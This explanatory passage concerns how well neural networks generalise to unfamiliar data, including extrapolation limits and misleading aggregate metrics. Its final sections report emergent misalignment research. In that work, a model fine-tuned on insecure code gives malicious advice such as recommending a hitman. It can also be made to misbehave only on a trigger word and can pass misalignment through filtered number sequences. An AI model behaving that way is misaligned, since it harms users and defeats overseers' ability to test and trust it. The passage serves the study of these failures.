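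The pattern is most useful for comparing models whose ordinary scores clearly differ. It cannot distinguish between copies of a model with the same ordinary score, such as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, whose accuracy on pixelated photographs varied with the random seed.

On some data, there is no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on unfamiliar ones. One of Miller and colleagues' tasks was to find tumours in tissue images from hospitals that stain and photograph their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's scores over ten training runs, so the random seed does not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably.

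### Agreement between separately trained networks

Using the line to predict a score requires knowing its slope and position, which normally means having labels for the unfamiliar data. Baek and colleagues took pairs of networks and counted how often both gave the same label, which doesn't require knowing the correct one. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and position. A developer can therefore fit the line for agreement and use it to estimate accuracy.

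For the CIFAR-10 example, the agreement line gives 89% and the accuracy line 88%. The match was worse on a second new version of CIFAR-10, where the lines give 88% and 84%. On the datasets where the pattern held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were on average within about 2 percentage points of the true error. On the tumour images, agreement was about as scattered as accuracy (*R*² of 0.23 and 0.26), so a developer could have seen from unlabelled images that ordinary accuracy was a poor guide there.

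Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and among the kinds of model that Baek and colleagues tried, only neural networks showed the match. Agreement can also mislead. If every network learns to recognise camels by the sand behind them, the networks will agree about a cow on a beach and all be wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting accuracy without labels and found that they failed when the groups in the data depended on strong misleading cues of this sort. On groups without such cues, the ranking of models by agreement correlated with their true ranking at 0.68 to 0.92.

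Perplexity, which measures how little probability a language model gives to the correct tokens, can also fail to predict performance on unfamiliar data. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), it had a correlation of −0.94 with performance on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, however, the version of the model with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because it was very confident in its errors.

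### Failures hidden in an average

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on part of the data falls. Suppose that 80% of the unfamiliar inputs are easy and the rest have misleading backgrounds. Model A is right on 90% of the easy inputs and 60% of the others, for an average of 84%. Model B is right on 95% and 50%, for an average of 86%. Model B has the higher average but is less accurate on the inputs with misleading backgrounds.

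In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets of unfamiliar data on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found some, occasionally covering more than half of the unfamiliar data. A search like this can find subsets by chance, but many of these were large and contained examples with a recognisable theme, which makes chance a less likely explanation. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical case from this work, in which some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, though their average performance there was high.

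*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs is an artefact of benchmarks in which misleading cues never change in a harmful way. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, had already shown that the line can slope downwards. Wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise them, are enough to make models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs do worse on unfamiliar ones.

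The lines are still useful despite these results. A new collection of similar photographs probably keeps most of the cues that worked in the old one, in which case ordinary accuracy is good evidence of how well a model will do on the new collection. The argument from training is much weaker if a cue might reverse, and that risk cannot be detected from a line whose points come from data where the cue held.

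### Errors far from the data

A network's architecture can determine the form of its outputs far from the training data even when it cannot make them correct. The most common example is a network of ReLU units, whose output must eventually continue in a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu and colleagues showed that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range, at least along straight lines from the origin. Their theorem covers two-layer networks trained by gradient descent.

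If the target is linear and the training data are varied enough, the network can learn to extrapolate correctly. Otherwise its errors grow with distance from the training data. Suppose a network learns *x*² up to *x* = 4 and then continues in a straight line at the curve's slope there, 8. At *x* = 10 it outputs 64 instead of 100, and at *x* = 100 it outputs 784 instead of 10,000.

In a classifier, the same straight lines produce unjustified confidence. A classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Suppose the score for "hammer" leads the score for "wrench" by half the distance from the data. At a distance of 2 the lead is 1, which gives "hammer" a probability of 73%. At a distance of 20 the lead is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, although there is no more evidence for "hammer" than before. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018)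 proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence almost always grows this way in ReLU classifiers. They also found that training a network to give low-confidence predictions on such inputs helped considerably.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. If 60% of the training photographs show hammers, the network would drift towards a probability of 60% for "hammer". This may be consistent with the proof by Hein and colleagues, which concerns an input that grows without limit. A photograph's pixels have a maximum value, so even a very strange photograph may not be far from the training data in that sense.

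Other designs lead to other forms of error:

| Design | Output far from the data |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Continues in a straight line |
| Tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1 | Approaches a constant |
| Polynomial networks | Follows a polynomial of limited degree |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard spread | Stays within a fixed bound |

*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the result for tanh, and *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) gives the one for polynomial networks. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of extremely wide networks to prove the bound for any training set. A bound rules out absurdly large predictions, which is valuable if a network predicts a person's age, for example. It also means that a network trained to compute *x*² will be wrong once *x* is large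 enough, because *x*² grows without limit.

A network's error can take a different form from what its individual units suggest. A GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues measured a network of GELU units and found that it diverged on both sides. This is probably because units with negative input weights grow in the opposite direction, and a trained network usually contains units with both positive and negative weights.

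*Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that trained networks also often extrapolate well beyond the distance that existing guarantees allow. Its own guarantees depend on how smooth the true function is so, like the argument from design, they replace uncertainty about the test distribution with an assumption about the function being learned.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

The hardest predictions concern a language model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to deceive people or give harmful advice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also gave malicious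 answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Three control experiments did not produce similar behaviour. One used answers containing secure code, and another trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The third used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

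Other researchers have since produced the effect in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on a taste for toilet humour, with no malicious content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of bad advice in the prompt without changing the weights, either as demonstrations of how the assistant replies or as documents with the same content.

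| Training or prompt | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0% | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code, GPT-4o | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| Insecure code, GPT-4.1 | About 50% | Betley and colleagues |
| Medical advice | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
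| Sports advice | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Aesthetic preferences | 5.9% | *Position* |
| Toilet humour | 4.5% | *Position* |
| Financial advice in the prompt, as demonstrations | 32.4% | *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* |
| The same advice in the prompt, as documents | 0.7% | *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* |

The studies used different questions and models, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect is well established, but its size is harder to predict. Betley and colleagues report that larger models generally showed more of it, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation to model size across eight models and thirteen datasets. It trained each of the 104 combinations only once, so some of the variation it reports may come from the random seed.

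The architecture does not require the misbehaviour to spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found weights that give the bad advice without the broader change. Training reached these weights only with an added penalty based on the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The broad solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to small changes in the weights, so training has a soft bias towards it. In a survey registered before the results, experts failed to predict the effect. They knew the design and had a description of the training data, but could not tell from these which new questions would resemble requests for code in the respects that matter.

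Some of those respects are superficial. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared.

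Reading the training data for harmful content is not enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

### Evidence about a model's dispositions

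To argue from a network's design that it will behave correctly on untested questions, we would need a set of transformations that turn tested questions into untested ones, and a rule for how the right answer changes. For rotations, both can be written in one line of mathematics. Nobody knows how to write down a transformation that turns a request for code into a question about a marriage, let alone one that also turns a good answer to the first into a good answer to the second. The correct behaviour also depends on context that a symmetry would ignore. For example, code with a security flaw is a fine answer to a teacher who asked for a sample of flawed code, but the same code is a harmful answer to a customer who didn't ask for the flaw.

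A developer could also impose a narrower symmetry by running a model on a multiple-choice question with the options in every order and averaging the results for each option. The order then could not affect the answer, whatever the model's weights. But a model that preferred the harmful option would still choose it in every order.

Developers therefore have to argue from training, and can at best strengthen the premises of that argument. The first step is to test the model that people will use. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but this did not predict how the version fine-tuned on insecure code would behave. Testing several fine-tuning runs also shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the random seed.

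The choice of questions matters more than the number of answers. Betley and colleagues' main test has only eight questions, even if sampling 50 answers to each gives 400 answers. Tests should deliberately vary the topic and the format, since random sampling misses rare triggers. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a certain trigger word appears in the prompt. If one prompt in a million contains the word, 300 random tests have a 0.03% chance of including it.

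Separate rates for deception, harmful advice and other behaviours are more informative than a single total. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar totals could behave very differently, and that one behaviour could change greatly even when the total was low. A developer can also measure the probability a model assigns to a fixed harmful answer, instead of waiting for the model to produce one. An answer with a probability of 0.1% will usually be missing from 300 samples, but the developer can still compare its probability before and after fine-tuning.

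Measurements inside the model may eventually help to check the second premise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards. It also reports that fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar ways on training and test questions. If this holds more widely, developers could measure which questions resemble the training data in the model's internal activity, instead of guessing. Soligo and colleagues found that different misaligned models share one internal direction, which a developer could monitor. However, Rao and colleagues found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

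A developer can still reason from design about the system around the model. If a program gives the model no means of sending payments, the model cannot send one, whatever its weights. This holds only if the code has no flaw that opens another route, and engineers can examine the code directly. The restriction limits what the model can do if it is badly disposed, but does not establish whether it is.
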